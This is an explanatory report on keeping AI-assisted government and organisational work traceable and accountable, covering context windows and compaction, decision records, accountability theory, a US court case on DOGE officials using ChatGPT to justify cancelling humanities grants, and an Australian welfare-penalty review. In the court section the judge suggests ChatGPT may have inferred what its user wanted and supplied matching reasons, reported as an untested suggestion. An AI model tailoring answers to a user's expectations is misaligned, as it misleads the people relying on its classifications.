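# Keeping long-running AI work traceable and accountable when sessions end and staff change

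## What has to survive when sessions end and staff leave

Many organisations now use AI systems to analyse data, draft recommendations and carry out routine steps in work that goes on for years. They may later have to explain that work to a court, an auditor, a regulator or a customer. This is harder once sessions have ended and staff have left. An AI model works from a limited length of text, which disappears when the session ends unless somebody saves it, and the people who set the work up move to other jobs. The organisation then has to rely on what somebody wrote down and kept.

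*Traceability* is the ability to follow a result back to its sources, steps, versions and authorisations, and forward to its effects. *Accountability* is the obligation of an identifiable person or body to explain and justify conduct to others who can judge it and impose consequences. An organisation can have traceability without accountability if it knows exactly how a result came about but nobody has the job of answering for it.

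### One programme over four quarters

A city housing department that inspects rented flats for damp and mould is running a *programme*, which is organised work with a continuing purpose that runs across quarters or years and outlasts individual staff and tools.

In the first quarter, an analyst gives an AI model 4,000 past complaints and the inspectors' findings, and asks which kinds turned out to be serious. According to the model's answer, complaints that mentioned only condensation were rarely serious. The analyst edits the answer into a two-page paper recommending that such complaints wait up to 60 days for an inspection instead of 14.

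In the second quarter the head of inspections approves the recommendation, except that no home with a child under five goes into the slow queue. The department then automates the step with an *agent*, an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a goal, usually by calling tools such as email, databases or code. This agent reads each new complaint, looks up the household, assigns a queue and emails the tenant. The exception for small children becomes a *standing instruction*, a rule meant to apply to all later work. Other examples are a spending limit or a ban on outside email.

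The analyst leaves in the third quarter, and the IT office closes the analyst's account along with the saved chats. In the fourth quarter the supplier retires the model, and an engineer switches the agent to the successor model. That week, a tenant with a two-year-old reports condensation. Seven weeks later no inspector has come, and the tenant goes to the city's ombudsman.

The ombudsman wants to know what evidence supported the 60-day rule, and whether the agent's instructions included the exception on the day the complaint arrived. The ombudsman also wants to know which of the two models read the complaint, whether any member of staff checked the result, and who is now responsible for the agent.

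The department's records determine how much of this it can answer. A *log* is a time-stamped record of events, such as inputs, outputs, tool calls and approvals. An investigator could use one to find the minute when the agent put the complaint in the slow queue. A *decision record* covers a single decision, such as the approval in the second quarter. It includes the evidence, the AI's contribution, the versions and rules in force, the human review and the person responsible. The *retention period* is how long the department must or may keep a record before deleting it. If the department keeps agent logs for 30 days, the entry for this complaint was gone before the tenant contacted the ombudsman.

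An investigator would also need to find the people responsible for the system. The *owner* of an AI system is the named person or role that answers for it and has authority to change or stop it. A *model inventory* is an organisation's list of the models it uses, with their purpose, limits, status and responsible people. An *agent register* lists its AI agents, with their owners, permissions, tools and status. The housing department had neither list. Colleagues took their questions about the agent to the analyst, but after the third quarter they had no one to ask.

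### What a model can use in a session

*Session memory* is the information a model can use because it is in the text of the current session. Developers call the space for that text the context window. *Context windows*, a page of technical documentation from the AI company Anthropic, defines it as all the text a model can refer to while generating a response, including the response itself, and distinguishes it from the much larger body of text used to train the model. Anthropic measures the window in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its current Claude models accept up to a million tokens, and some older ones accept 200,000.

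Everything in the session uses up that space: the developer's opening instructions (the system prompt), each message, document and image, the descriptions of the available tools, the results those tools return, and the model's own output and reasoning. At 300 tokens each, 4,000 complaints come to 1.2 million tokens, which is over the limit of one million, so the housing analyst could not have given the model all of them at once. The analysis must have used batches, a sample or summaries, and anyone checking it later would need to know which. The model may still fail to use material that does fit, because accuracy and recall decline as the text grows, an effect Anthropic calls context rot.

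What happens when the window fills depends on the software. If the input alone is too long, Anthropic's interface for developers returns an error. If a response reaches the limit halfway, it stops there. Some chat products push out the oldest text as new text comes in. For long-running work the company recommends *compaction*, which replaces the earlier part of a session with a shorter summary so that the agent can continue. In the automatic version, which Anthropic's *Compaction* describes, the system:

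1. detects that the input has passed a set number of tokens;
2. generates a summary of the conversation so far;
3. stores the summary in a special block;
4. continues the response from the summary.

On later requests, the system drops every message before the block. According to Anthropic's *Compaction overview*, developers can also request a summary when they choose or write their own summariser, and some of these methods keep only the most recent exchanges word for word. If the housing department had put the exception for small children in an early message instead of the system prompt, the agent would have kept only as much of it as the summary did. The department's own software may still have the original messages, but only if someone arranged for it to save them.

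Once a session ends, a model can access only what the product carries over from it. Products with memory store text outside the model and insert some of it into later sessions, where it takes up space in the context window. This stored text is one kind of *persistent state*, meaning information kept between sessions that can affect what an agent does later. Other kinds include task lists, permissions and credentials. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) warn in *Always-On Agents* that a stored credential can keep granting access long after the user meant it to lapse.

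Engineers built memory, compaction and the clearing of old tool results to keep agents working. *Context Engineering for AI Agents* (He, 2026), a guide from Anthropic, compares them as ways to handle material that accumulates until the agent hits the token limit or the user is paying for text that no longer helps. Discarding a superseded note makes sense for that purpose, but an ombudsman may need that note.

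### What an organisation forgets when people leave

Economists have measured a similar loss among human workers. In *On the Determinants of Organizational Forgetting*, David and Brachet (2011) studied ambulance firms in Mississippi, using data that followed individual paramedics. They reconstructed experience from about 613,000 runs to injured patients between 1991 and 2005. They measured performance over the last five of those years by the time from the alert to arrival at hospital, which averaged 36 minutes. Dispatchers choose an ambulance by distance and availability, so experienced crews do not systematically get easier cases.

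The basic model treats a firm's experience as a stock that shrinks each quarter while new runs add to it:

*E*ₜ = *λE*ₜ₋₁ + *q*ₜ

Here *E*ₜ is the stock in quarter *t*, *q*ₜ is the number of recent runs, and *λ* is the share of old experience that still helps. David and Brachet estimated *λ* at 0.699. After four quarters, about 24 per cent of the original stock remains (0.699⁴).

They then separated the people who stayed from the people who left. Among those who stayed, 77.1 per cent of past experience carried over from one quarter to the next, and the other 22.9 per cent was lost through fading skill. Among those who had left, only 36.9 per cent carried over. The difference between the two rates, 40.2 percentage points, is the effect of turnover. For an average paramedic whose replacement has no experience, they attribute about 62 per cent of the forgetting to turnover. In their introduction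 they also suggest, but did not test, that failing to record experience makes both losses worse, because existing staff have no records to refresh their memories and newcomers have none to consult.

These numbers measure speed at a practised task and should not be applied to an office analyst. Estimates also vary with the data. Peter Thompson went back to archival sources on American wartime shipbuilding, a well-known case in this literature, for *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?* (2007). He found much lower rates of forgetting than earlier researchers had reported.

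Two studies give more direct evidence that fixed procedures soften the effect of departures. *Managing the Impact of Employee Turnover on Performance* used 48 months of data from a large retail chain's US stores. On average, higher turnover went with lower profit margins and worse customer service. The harm was pronounced in stores whose managers tolerated deviations from standard procedures, but did not appear where managers enforced them. Hong (2025), in *When does employee turnover matter?*, found a similar pattern in IT projects at 94 US federal agencies from fiscal years 2015 to 2021. Standardised tasks and centralised authority under chief information officers reduced the delays that went with staff turnover. Neither study was an experiment, so disciplined stores and agencies may have had other advantages too.

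The retail study limits its advice to work that consists of repeating known tasks. That limit matters for traceability because a written procedure preserves how to do something, but not necessarily the reasons for it. New staff at the housing department could follow the procedure and sort every complaint correctly without knowing why it gives 60 days or who agreed to that.

### Notes, logs and decision records

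People use "memory" to mean several different things in an AI system. Suppose the agent's stored notes include the line "condensation only: 60-day queue". The agent can carry on working from that line, but an investigator needs a log to find out what it did with one tenant's complaint. The investigator also needs a decision record to establish that the head of inspections approved the rule and had the power to do so.

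The three also need different handling. Working notes are useful only if the agent or its developer can shorten and overwrite them. A log loses most of its value as evidence if anyone can edit it later. An approval has to come from a person with the authority to give it, so an agent's note of "approved" does not count as one, even if it is accurate.

TechTarget, a trade publication for IT professionals, makes a related distinction between an audit trail and a decision trail. It says an audit trail covers what happened, when, which user or system did it, whether somebody approved it and whether the step finished. It proposes that a decision trail cover more. The table applies the proposed contents of a decision trail to the second-quarter approval, and the last column is a judgement about typical logs.

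| Contents of the decision record | In the housing example | Would a log hold it? |
|---|---|---|
| Source data or evidence | The complaints and findings the model actually received | Seldom in full |
| Prompts, instructions or triggers | The analyst's question to the model | Yes, if the log stores full text |
| The AI's summaries, scores or recommendations | The model's answer before the analyst edited it | Yes, if the log stores full text |
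| Confidence, uncertainty and exceptions | A warning that few complaints came from homes with small children | Only if it was in the stored output |
| Human changes, comments and overrides | The exception for children under five, and the reason for it | The change perhaps, the reason seldom |
| Approvals and escalations | The approval by the head of inspections | Yes |
| Policies and rules that applied | The 14-day standard, and the rule on who may alter it | Usually not |
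| The final decision and its owner | The 60-day rule with its exception; the head of inspections | A user account, but not who must answer |

TechTarget's list also includes preserving these records for audit or review. The list is a practitioner's proposal that nobody has tested as a standard. It is sensible, but it omits the model version, which a programme that outlasts its models needs to record.

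Much of what a log lacks never passed through the software. For example, the head of inspections may have added the exception after a conversation in a corridor. A log may also not show what the reviewer read. The head of inspections read the analyst's two pages but not the complaints, so the record should contain those pages as they stood that day. As TechTarget points out, a person can make the final decision and still start from a version of the facts that software has selected and summarised.

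One decision record for the new rule would be enough, with a log for the thousands of complaints that follow. The switch of models in the fourth quarter also deserves its own record, which is the one most likely to be missing because the switch looked like maintenance to the engineer. The ombudsman can learn from the decision record that the exception existed, but needs the log to check whether the agent applied it to the family with the two-year-old.

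### Who has to answer

Good records alone do not oblige anyone to explain them. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), an article on European government, Mark Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor, which is a person or organisation, and a forum, such as a superior, parliament, court or audit office. The relationship usually has several stages. The actor must inform the forum about its conduct and justify it, and the forum can question the account and then pass judgement, which may have consequences for the actor.

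Scholars disagree about whether the possibility of sanctions belongs in the definition of accountability. Bovens thinks it does, because without it the actor is only volunteering information. He prefers the broader word "consequences", since ombudsmen in many countries obtain redress even though they cannot formally punish anyone. He also says transparency is not enough. If the housing department published every log it has, it would not be accountable in his sense until a particular forum could examine them and demand an explanation. On this definition, the actor is the department or one of its officials, not the agent.

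With accountability of this kind, people ask for an explanation after the conduct, sometimes long after, when those involved may have left. *An Interactionist View of Accountability*, a later academic paper, also stresses that accountability looks backwards.

Even if they have all stayed, it can be hard to say which of them should answer. Dennis Thompson, in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), called this the problem of many hands, in which so many officials contribute to a decision in so many ways that it is difficult to hold any one of them morally responsible. The analyst only made a recommendation. The head of inspections approved a rule that, with its exception, was reasonable. The engineer replaced a model that the supplier was about to withdraw. Bovens adds the effect of time, which he says leaves a mixture of "fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions". Officials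 inherit practices whose origins they do not know, introduce rules of their own, and often leave before anyone can see whether the rules work.

According to Bovens, a forum can deal with the problem by holding to account the organisation itself, the official at the top, any member on behalf of all, or each individual in proportion to what that person did. He considers individual accountability the fairest, and holding one member to account for all rarely acceptable outside small collegiate bodies such as cabinets. In a long programme, the forum can still question the city and its current housing director after the analyst has left, but they will need records to give useful answers. It can judge individuals by their contributions only if somebody recorded those contributions at the time.

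In *Designing Responsibility*, Dennis Thompson (2017) defends individual responsibility against some familiar excuses. "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have" fails because it would excuse every official in turn. Ignorance of a particular mistake is also no excuse if a competent official should have expected mistakes of that kind. For example, an engineer's manager might reasonably have expected that changing the model could change how the agent sorts complaints.

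The 9/11 Commission, which Thompson discusses, provided traceability without accountability. It interviewed hundreds of people, and its 567-page report of July 2004 gave a detailed account of how the attacks happened, but it deliberately blamed no individuals. One of its co-chairs later explained that a list of culprits would have broken up the commission. Thompson finds the political calculation understandable but argues that it did serious harm, partly by leaving later officials with poorer guidance.

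He also concedes that looking for culprits in the past has limits. The harm may be far greater than any one person's fault, and some of those who designed a faulty process "are no longer around". He proposes naming particular people in advance who must monitor how the organisation works and change it or recommend changes, so that everybody knows whom to blame if the task is neglected. These people need enough independence to resist pressure and enough inside knowledge to spot trouble, and he admits that these two requirements are in tension.

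Thompson wants new offices created specifically for this responsibility, and does not think adding a line to existing job descriptions is enough. This goes much further than entering an owner's name on an agent register. In the housing department, such an owner would have to understand how the agent sorts complaints, and be able to stop it even when the managers whose backlog it keeps down would rather leave it running.

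## How a US court reconstructed AI recommendations to cancel humanities grants

In early April 2025, more than 1,400 scholars, museums, universities and other bodies received letters cancelling their grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a US federal agency that funds research and public programmes in subjects such as history and philosophy. The grants totalled over $100 million. Each letter ended with the name of the agency's acting chairman, Michael McDonald. On 7 May 2026, Colleen McMahon, a federal judge in New York, found in her *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* that two officials from outside the agency, rather than McDonald, had chosen which grants to cancel, and that they had used ChatGPT to justify many of their choices.

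The two officials, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, worked for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which President Trump set up in January 2025 to cut federal spending. Neither had worked in government or managed grants before. Three scholarly associations sued in May 2025, and the Authors Guild and a group of individual grant holders filed a separate suit that month. McMahon decided both cases together without a trial. Some details below come from the American Council of Learned Societies' *Plaintiffs’ Statement of Undisputed Material Facts* (2026). It presents one side's case, but it cites emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony for each point, and the government admitted some of those points.

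### From staff ratings to a merged list

On his first day in office, Trump ordered agencies to end grants connected with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), as far as the law allowed, and gave similar orders on environmental justice and "gender ideology". In February, the NEH's chief information officer, Brett Bobley, asked staff to review every award since January 2021. They rated each one high, medium, low or "N/A" in a spreadsheet, sometimes with a reason, but no grants were cancelled at this stage. For example, they rated a book about Black and Indigenous farmers "high" because it discussed racial discrimination and the taking of Indigenous land.

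Before he first met the NEH's leaders on 12 March, Fox had done his own search of grant descriptions for words such as "tribal", "immigrants", "equality", "melting pot" and "gay". He called these words "Detection Codes" and sorted the grants he found into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants". He later testified that the labels reflected his and Cavanaugh's subjective views. The day after the meeting, Adam Wolfson, the NEH's assistant chair for programmes, sent Fox and Cavanaugh the staff ratings.

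Fox then turned to the grants that staff had rated "N/A", of which there were 1,162 according to the American Council of Learned Societies. He gave ChatGPT the short description of each grant from the spreadsheet and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He instructed it to answer factually in under 120 characters, beginning with "Yes." or "No." followed by a brief explanation. Fox did not define DEI, and he testified that he did not know how ChatGPT understood the term. He and Cavanaugh did not read the grant applications or look at project websites.

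ChatGPT answered "Yes" for the restoration of a Dutch colonial house in Albany, an edition of the surviving inscribed laws of ancient Rome, and the preservation of Boston Pops radio concerts. It also answered "Yes" for a discussion series on Chinese American veterans, but "No" for one that brought veterans in West Texas together to read war literature. McMahon suggests that ChatGPT may have inferred what its user wanted and supplied reasons to match. Nobody tested that, and the prompt's wording explains much of the pattern, since almost any project about a culture or a community relates to DEI "at all". Without a definition of DEI, an investigator also has no standard for judging a particular answer wrong. Neither document identifies the version of ChatGPT that Fox used.

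Fox then merged the two sets of results. Staff had graded their concerns, but he marked every grant they had flagged as "Yes", which removed the distinction between "low" and "high" concerns. The "DEI Rationale" column contained either a note that the NEH had identified DEI involvement or ChatGPT's explanation, word for word. McDonald received the list without knowing that ChatGPT had written any of it. After learning this, he testified that he did not consider it an appropriate way to choose which grants to cancel.

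A grant could still be cancelled if ChatGPT answered "No". Fox and Cavanaugh presumed that the remaining Biden-era awards were wasteful and marked them for cancellation unless they fitted the new administration's priorities. McDonald and Wolfson could suggest exceptions, but not for anything on the DEI list. Most of the grants that escaped cancellation were for archival projects, such as the papers of George Washington and Thomas Jefferson.

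| List or outcome | Number of grants |
|---|---|
| Biden-era grants with money left, on a list Cavanaugh sent on 12 March | 1,295 |
| Grants that staff rated "N/A" and Fox put to ChatGPT | 1,162 |
| Grants marked "Yes" for DEI on the merged list | 1,057 |
| Biden-era grants that neither staff nor ChatGPT had flagged | about 400 |
| Grants on the lists "to cancel" | about 1,477 |
| Biden-era grants spared | about 40 |
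| Grants terminated | more than 1,400 |

These figures don't add up exactly because they come from lists made on different days for different purposes. Neither McMahon nor the plaintiffs give a total for ChatGPT's "Yes" answers. If the 400 or so unflagged grants were all among the 1,162, there were roughly 760 "Yes" answers.

### One film grant, step by step

One of the grants was for a documentary about the Colfax Massacre of 1873, in which a white militia killed Black citizens in Louisiana. The project description called it "the single greatest incidence of anti-Black violence during Reconstruction". NEH staff rated the grant "N/A". Neither the ruling nor the plaintiffs' statement shows whether Fox's keyword search also caught it.

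Fox gave ChatGPT the description, and it answered that the film "explores a historical event that significantly impacted Black civil rights" and was therefore relevant to DEI. He carried that explanation over to the merged list, which kept ChatGPT's assessment instead of the staff's conflicting one.

On 1 April McDonald emailed Fox and asked him to spare the grants that staff had rated "N/A", writing that "we think these projects are harmless when it comes to promoting DEI". Fox and Cavanaugh refused. McDonald had argued for these grants as a group, and there is no sign that anyone reconsidered the Colfax film individually.

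The termination notices were form letters with a space for the grant number. The version McMahon reproduces does not mention DEI, race or ChatGPT. It states the grant no longer serves the agency's needs and priorities, and that it "materially fails to comply" with the grant agreement, although nobody had checked whether individual grant holders were complying. It also cites an executive order of 19 February 2025 as a mandate for the NEH to cut activities that no statute requires. McDonald later acknowledged that this order does not mention the NEH.

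The filmmakers could not have traced such a letter to the sentence in Fox's spreadsheet, and the connection emerged only in the lawsuit. Fox testified in January 2026 that ChatGPT had been right about the film because "It's focused on a singular race." McDonald testified that he disagreed. McMahon relied on the spreadsheet and Fox's testimony to conclude that the government had cancelled the grant because of its racial subject.

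She had access to the sentence because Fox had pasted ChatGPT's answers into a spreadsheet. She cites that spreadsheet, not a ChatGPT log, for both the prompt and the answers. Asking ChatGPT the same question in 2026 would have shown only its answer at that time, and a newer model might answer differently from the one Fox used.

### The name on the letters

The law that created the NEH gives its chairperson the power to make grants, but the chairperson must normally wait for the advice of a council of private citizens. It gives DOGE no role. Who had decided to cancel the grants was therefore central to the case, and the government maintained throughout that McDonald had decided and DOGE had only advised him.

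Some evidence supported this. McDonald's name was on the letters, and he testified that he "was the final decider". Trump also ordered agency heads to review their grants "in consultation with" DOGE staff, which would leave the decision with the agency head.

Documents from the time indicated that DOGE staff, not McDonald, had decided which grants to cancel. McDonald had emailed Fox on 1 April that "it's your decision on whether to discontinue funding any of the projects". Cavanaugh testified that he and Fox "both rejected" McDonald's recommendation. Fox sent the notices from a Microsoft email account outside the NEH's official system, and DOGE staff typed McDonald's signature. Bobley wrote to one grant holder that DOGE had cancelled the award without NEH staff realising. McMahon concluded that McDonald's only decision had been to let DOGE use his name, which she called "a fig leaf".

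The letters told grant holders to contact McDonald with urgent questions. At his deposition (sworn questioning before trial), he could not explain why some grants had been kept and others canceled. For instance, he did not know why Fox and Cavanaugh had kept a grant to add 200 entries on the Revolutionary era to an encyclopedia of Virginia. In Bovens's terms, the letters directed people to an official who could not give an account of the conduct. Naming him in a register as the owner of the process would not have enabled him to give one.

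According to McMahon, the government also suggested that any classification by viewpoint came from ChatGPT, and that Fox had used the tool only to identify how a grant might relate to DEI. Fox called the answers an "intermediary step". McMahon replied that DOGE had chosen the tool, written the prompt and adopted the results. Neither Fox nor the government could name a grant that he had kept after reading ChatGPT's explanation and disagreeing with it. McMahon held that when the government adopts an AI system's classifications in its official actions, they count as the government's own under the Constitution.

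That part of her reasoning would have led to the same result even if every ChatGPT answer had been a fair reading of the project, though she was dismissive of the explanation about the Dutch house.

### Twenty-seven documents

The Administrative Procedure Act is the general law on how US federal agencies must act. When someone challenges an agency's decision under the Act, the court normally works from the *administrative record*, the file of material behind the decision, which the agency compiles. The Act requires review of "the whole record", which courts read as everything the decision-makers considered, directly or indirectly. An agency may not hand over only the documents that support its case.

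The government first produced 27 documents, all from the NEH. They contained nothing about how anyone had selected the grants, who had applied any criteria, or any use of keyword searches or AI. On 18 December 2025 the court ruled that this was not the whole record, ordered the government to supplement it, and allowed discovery, in which each side can demand documents and testimony from the other.

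The court linked the demand for a complete file to another rule, that a judge must assess an agency's action on the grounds the agency relied on at the time. Lawyers cannot substitute a better reason later. If they could, officials could decide first and look for a justification only if somebody sued, and the court would review the lawyers' argument without learning whether the officials had considered the relevant facts. McMahon cites the Supreme Court's 2019 decision on adding a citizenship question to the census, which required agencies to give "genuine justifications" for important decisions and warned against turning judicial review into an "empty ritual".

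After the December order, the government produced about 3,700 more documents, including the first material on the keyword searches and ChatGPT. The emails and spreadsheets had existed all along. According to McMahon, the government had wrongly told the court that the first record was complete and had not made a good-faith search of all the relevant people and sources. An organisation can keep its files and still fail to produce a usable account of a decision if nobody brings them together or the people who hold them do not hand them over.

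The plaintiffs' lawyers filled gaps in the documents by questioning Cavanaugh, Fox, Wolfson and McDonald under oath over eight days in January 2026. They learned that Fox had given ChatGPT no definition of DEI, that he and Cavanaugh had read only the short descriptions, and that McDonald had not known about ChatGPT. No one had written these facts down, since most of them were about what people had not done or did not know.

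Testimony also showed that an authentic email, written at the time, was misleading about why the grants were cancelled. On 31 March 2025 Fox wrote to McDonald, "We're getting pressure from the top on this". Anyone reading only that email could reasonably have concluded that the White House was pressing for the cancellations. Cavanaugh testified that the White House had applied no such pressure and that the message was a tactic to speed McDonald up.

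The case also shows how slow such reconstruction can be. *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*, an entry in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's online case archive, describes a halt in October 2025 because a government shutdown kept the government's lawyers from working. It also reports that the plaintiffs accused the government of refusing to search DOGE's records at all. After the December order, the two sides fought over which documents were privileged. On 13 February 2026, McMahon wrote "Produce the documents now" on one of the plaintiffs' motions and said she was "quite tired" of these disputes.

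### The grounds of the judgment

McMahon did not cancel the terminations because the records were poor. She left the claims under the Administrative Procedure Act undecided, partly because recent emergency orders from the Supreme Court had put in doubt whether a district court could hear such claims about grants at all. The government had argued that the whole dispute was really about contracts and belonged in a specialised court that hears money claims against the United States. She rejected that argument for the other claims, and decided the case on three grounds:

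- DOGE had acted *ultra vires*, meaning beyond its legal powers, because Congress had given it no authority over NEH grants.
- The terminations violated the First Amendment, which protects free speech, by penalising projects for viewpoints associated with DEI and for their association with the Biden administration.
- They violated the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection by using race, religion, sex and other protected characteristics to select grants.

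The terminations would have been unlawful on each of these grounds even with perfect records. If Fox had defined DEI, logged every answer and told McDonald about ChatGPT, DOGE would still have lacked the power to cancel the grants, and the selection would still have been based on viewpoint and race.

Records affected what the plaintiffs could prove. In July 2025, before discovery, McMahon granted a preliminary injunction on free-speech grounds but found that the plaintiffs had not shown they were likely to win their claim that DOGE lacked authority. The record then contained no details of DOGE's part in selecting the grants and nothing about ChatGPT. Ten months later, with the emails and depositions available, she found that the evidence allowed only the conclusion that DOGE had made the decisions.

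On the merits, the government argued that it had lawfully carried out the president's orders, rewarded merit and reduced wasteful spending. It did not deny that it had cancelled many of the grants because of DEI. McMahon accepted that a new administration may set its own priorities for future grants within the law. But she found no evidence that anyone had compared the merit of projects before cancelling their grants.

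Her order declares the terminations unlawful and bars the government from giving them any effect. The government must withdraw the notices and tell every affected grant holder about the ruling. The order does not require immediate payment, and claims for money owed under a grant agreement belong in the specialised court.

### Messages that no longer exist

Some of the communications from those weeks are gone. McDonald, Fox and Cavanaugh had all used Signal, a messaging app that can delete messages automatically. In February 2026 the scholarly associations asked the court to penalise the government for the loss. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary of their motion, McDonald had set his messages to disappear after "a matter of days", and Cavanaugh had used Signal to send DOGE's leaders weekly "deletions scorecards" of terminated grants. The associations also cited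 the Federal Records Act, which they said gives federal employees 20 days to preserve records sent from unofficial messaging accounts.

The witnesses played down what had been lost. Fox said the real work had gone through email and government phones. Cavanaugh testified that he had first forwarded his Signal updates from his government email account, so copies survived. McDonald said he was generally familiar with the Federal Records Act but did not know he had to keep personal text messages.

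McMahon denied the request. She assumed, without deciding, that the government should have preserved some of the messages and had failed to take reasonable steps to do so. But the rule on lost electronic evidence also required the plaintiffs to show that the loss had harmed their case, and they had won without the messages. For the heaviest penalties, they had to prove that officials meant to deprive them of evidence, not just that officials were careless. The American Historical Association, one of the plaintiffs, states in *Important Win in NEH Lawsuit* that the documents show violations of federal records law. McMahon criticised the government's practices but made no finding that anyone had broken the Federal Records Act.

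The test she applied protects people in a lawsuit. The plaintiffs could do without the messages, but a future NEH chair or a historian might still want them for other reasons.

### Three weeks of work, a year of reconstruction

People changed posts throughout these events. The American Historical Association says the previous chair, Shelly Lowe, left on 12 March 2025. Fox and Cavanaugh first met the agency's leaders that same day. McDonald, until then the NEH's general counsel, became acting chairman. By 4 April, according to the association, the administration had put 75 per cent of the agency's staff on leave. By March 2026, *American Council of Learned Societies et al v. McDonald et al*, a page on the legal news service Law360, described the DOGE witnesses as "former" personnel, although the ruling still lists Fox and Cavanaugh as defendants in their official roles.

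By the time of the ruling, Wolfson had replaced McDonald both as acting chairman and as a defendant. The plaintiffs had sued McDonald as holder of the office, so the claim passed to Wolfson with the job. This meant someone could still answer for the agency in court, but knowledge of what had happened stayed with the individuals involved, so the lawyers still had to question McDonald and the two DOGE officials. McDonald may also return, as the American Council of Learned Societies (2026) mentions in its web announcement of the ruling that he was recently nominated as the NEH's permanent chair.

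The same page describes a separate appeal by the scholarly associations over the closing of NEH offices and programmes. McMahon had dismissed those claims in July 2025, and the appeal court was due to hear the case on 29 May 2026. The announcement was published too early to record any government appeal against the May judgment, so anyone relying on that judgment in December 2026 should check the court docket first.

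The case is limited evidence about long-running programmes because the review was short. DOGE's part took about three weeks, from the meeting on 12 March to the notices of 1 to 3 April, and the staff ratings had begun only in February. Reconstructing what happened took a year. Fox used ChatGPT for a single classification task, not as an agent that carried instructions from one quarter to the next, and the case involves neither a change of model nor a summary that dropped an earlier rule. The plaintiffs also had advantages that an ordinary auditor or a new manager would lack, including a court that could compel testimony and few people to question. All four witnesses testified within eleven months of the events, but McDonald still could not say why some grants had been kept.

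## Tracing government work afterwards in Australia and South Africa

Reviewers in Australia had to reconstruct seven years of automated penalties for people on income support, a much longer period than the court faced in the humanities case. They found that the responsible government department often could not show which law authorised a penalty or whether any official had decided to impose it. The reviewers' report later turned out to contain an invented court quotation and references to works that the department could not find.

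The penalties come from the Targeted Compliance Framework, which began on 1 July 2018. It checks whether unemployed people do what the government asks in return for income support, such as applying for jobs. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) runs it with Services Australia, which handles payments, and employment service providers, which deal with individual jobseekers. The software applies fixed rules and is not an AI model, but the reviewers later used AI.

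DEWR hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review the framework from December 2024 to June 2025. Deloitte's final report, *Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), has appeared in several versions. The version dated 26 September 2025 explains how the penalties work and what the reviewers found.

### From a missed appointment to a lost payment

Someone who misses an obligation for the first time normally gets only a reminder. If it happens again, the system may suspend the person's payment, and without a valid reason the person also gets a demerit point, which lasts six months. Three demerits lead to an interview about whether the requirements suit the person's circumstances, and five lead to a fuller assessment. If both find the person capable of meeting the requirements, a penalty phase of 91 days begins. During that phase:

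- a first failure costs one week's payment;
- a second costs two weeks' payment;
- a third cancels the payment, and the person must wait four weeks and apply again.

People who get through three months without a failure start afresh with no demerits.

In the last quarter of 2024, about 641,000 people a month had obligations of this kind. Over the quarter, roughly 195,000 had a payment suspended and 193,000 received a demerit. Providers' reports trigger many of these suspensions and demerits, and the software then processes most cases automatically.

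### How the law should reach the code

The rules for suspending a payment come in several layers. The Social Security (Administration) Act 1999 sets out the powers and their limits, and a ministerial instrument adds conditions. The policy in the Social Security Guide explains how officials should apply the Act and the instrument. *Business rules* then state what the software must do in each situation, and programmers turn those rules into code. If the layers match, an official can trace any penalty to the section of the Act that allows it, and can find the code to change when Parliament amends that section.

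Robodebt, an Australian welfare scheme, compared tax records with welfare records and automatically demanded repayment of supposed overpayments, without asking people for direct evidence of their income. In November 2019, in a case brought by Deanna Amato, the Federal Court made orders, agreed by both sides, confirming that averaged tax data alone could not establish that she owed a debt.

Deloitte checked how well the layers of the newer framework matched by interviewing staff and comparing law and policy with the documented business rules, and those rules with the code. The reviewers also traced rules they found in the code back to the law. They tested 368 rules and assigned each rule one of four verdicts.

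| Verdict | Meaning | Rules | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully met | The rule has a clear basis in law or policy, and the code carries it out with minimal gaps | 83 | 22.6% |
| Partially met | The code carries out only part of the rule, or law and policy only partly support it | 192 | 52.2% |
| Not met | Law and policy do not support the rule, or the reviewers could not identify it in the software | 62 | 16.8% |
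| No evidence | No documents or code show whether the software deals with the rule | 31 | 8.4% |

These results do not mean that 285 rules were unlawful. More than two-thirds of the rules keep the software working and do not come from the welfare programme itself. The "not met" verdict also does not distinguish between a rule missing from the code and a rule without a basis in policy. For example, one rule with that verdict blocks penalties for certain people with reduced capacity to work. If the code lacks the rule, those people have lost a protection, but if the rule merely lacks a basis in policy, they may have one that nobody authorised.

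Deloitte concedes that the comparison was partly subjective, because the reviewers had to use their judgement where documents were missing. But it reports that some of the rules that fell short concerned direct legal requirements, and it found no other mechanism that met those requirements.

Technical and policy staff both told the reviewers that no register linked the law to the software. Programmers often wrote changes directly into the code instead of updating the part of the system designed to hold rules, and they layered new rules over old ones without removing them. In most cases, nobody could establish when a rule had changed or whether a policy change was the reason. Staff had to reverse-engineer the software to explain what had happened to one person. Deloitte calls the lack of traceability "overwhelmingly, the most significant root cause" of the framework's problems.

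### One power to cancel payments

Section 42AF(2)(d) of the Act, which allows the government to cancel a payment for persistent failures, shows where the connection broke:

1. **The Act.** The head of the department, called the Secretary, or an official acting as the Secretary's delegate must be satisfied that the person has persistently failed to comply.
2. **The ministerial instrument.** A determination made in 2018 sets further procedures and conditions for using section 42AF(2).
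3. **Policy.** A third failure in the penalty phase leads to cancellation, after Services Australia staff have investigated.
4. **Business rules.** One rule starts the 91-day penalty phase once an assessment finds the person capable. The reviewers judged it "partially met".
5. **Code.** Between April 2022 and July 2024, the software cancelled payments without documented evidence that a delegate had reviewed the cases.

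Software can check whether somebody has failed three times, but the Act also requires an official to be satisfied. The code could have met that requirement by waiting for an official to record a decision. DEWR gave the reviewers no record of any such decisions, and the people the reviewers interviewed did not know of one. An internal document listed 41 key decisions in the system. A computer program made 30 of them entirely and played a substantial part in seven more. People mainly made the other four.

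Policy documents described human checks before a penalty, and staff repeatedly pointed the reviewers to them. Deloitte found that senior officials responsible for the programme, its design and its policy did not know that the software bypassed those checks. Some still did not know in May 2025, although the Secretary had publicly acknowledged the problem. Like McDonald at the NEH, they could not have accurately explained what they were responsible for.

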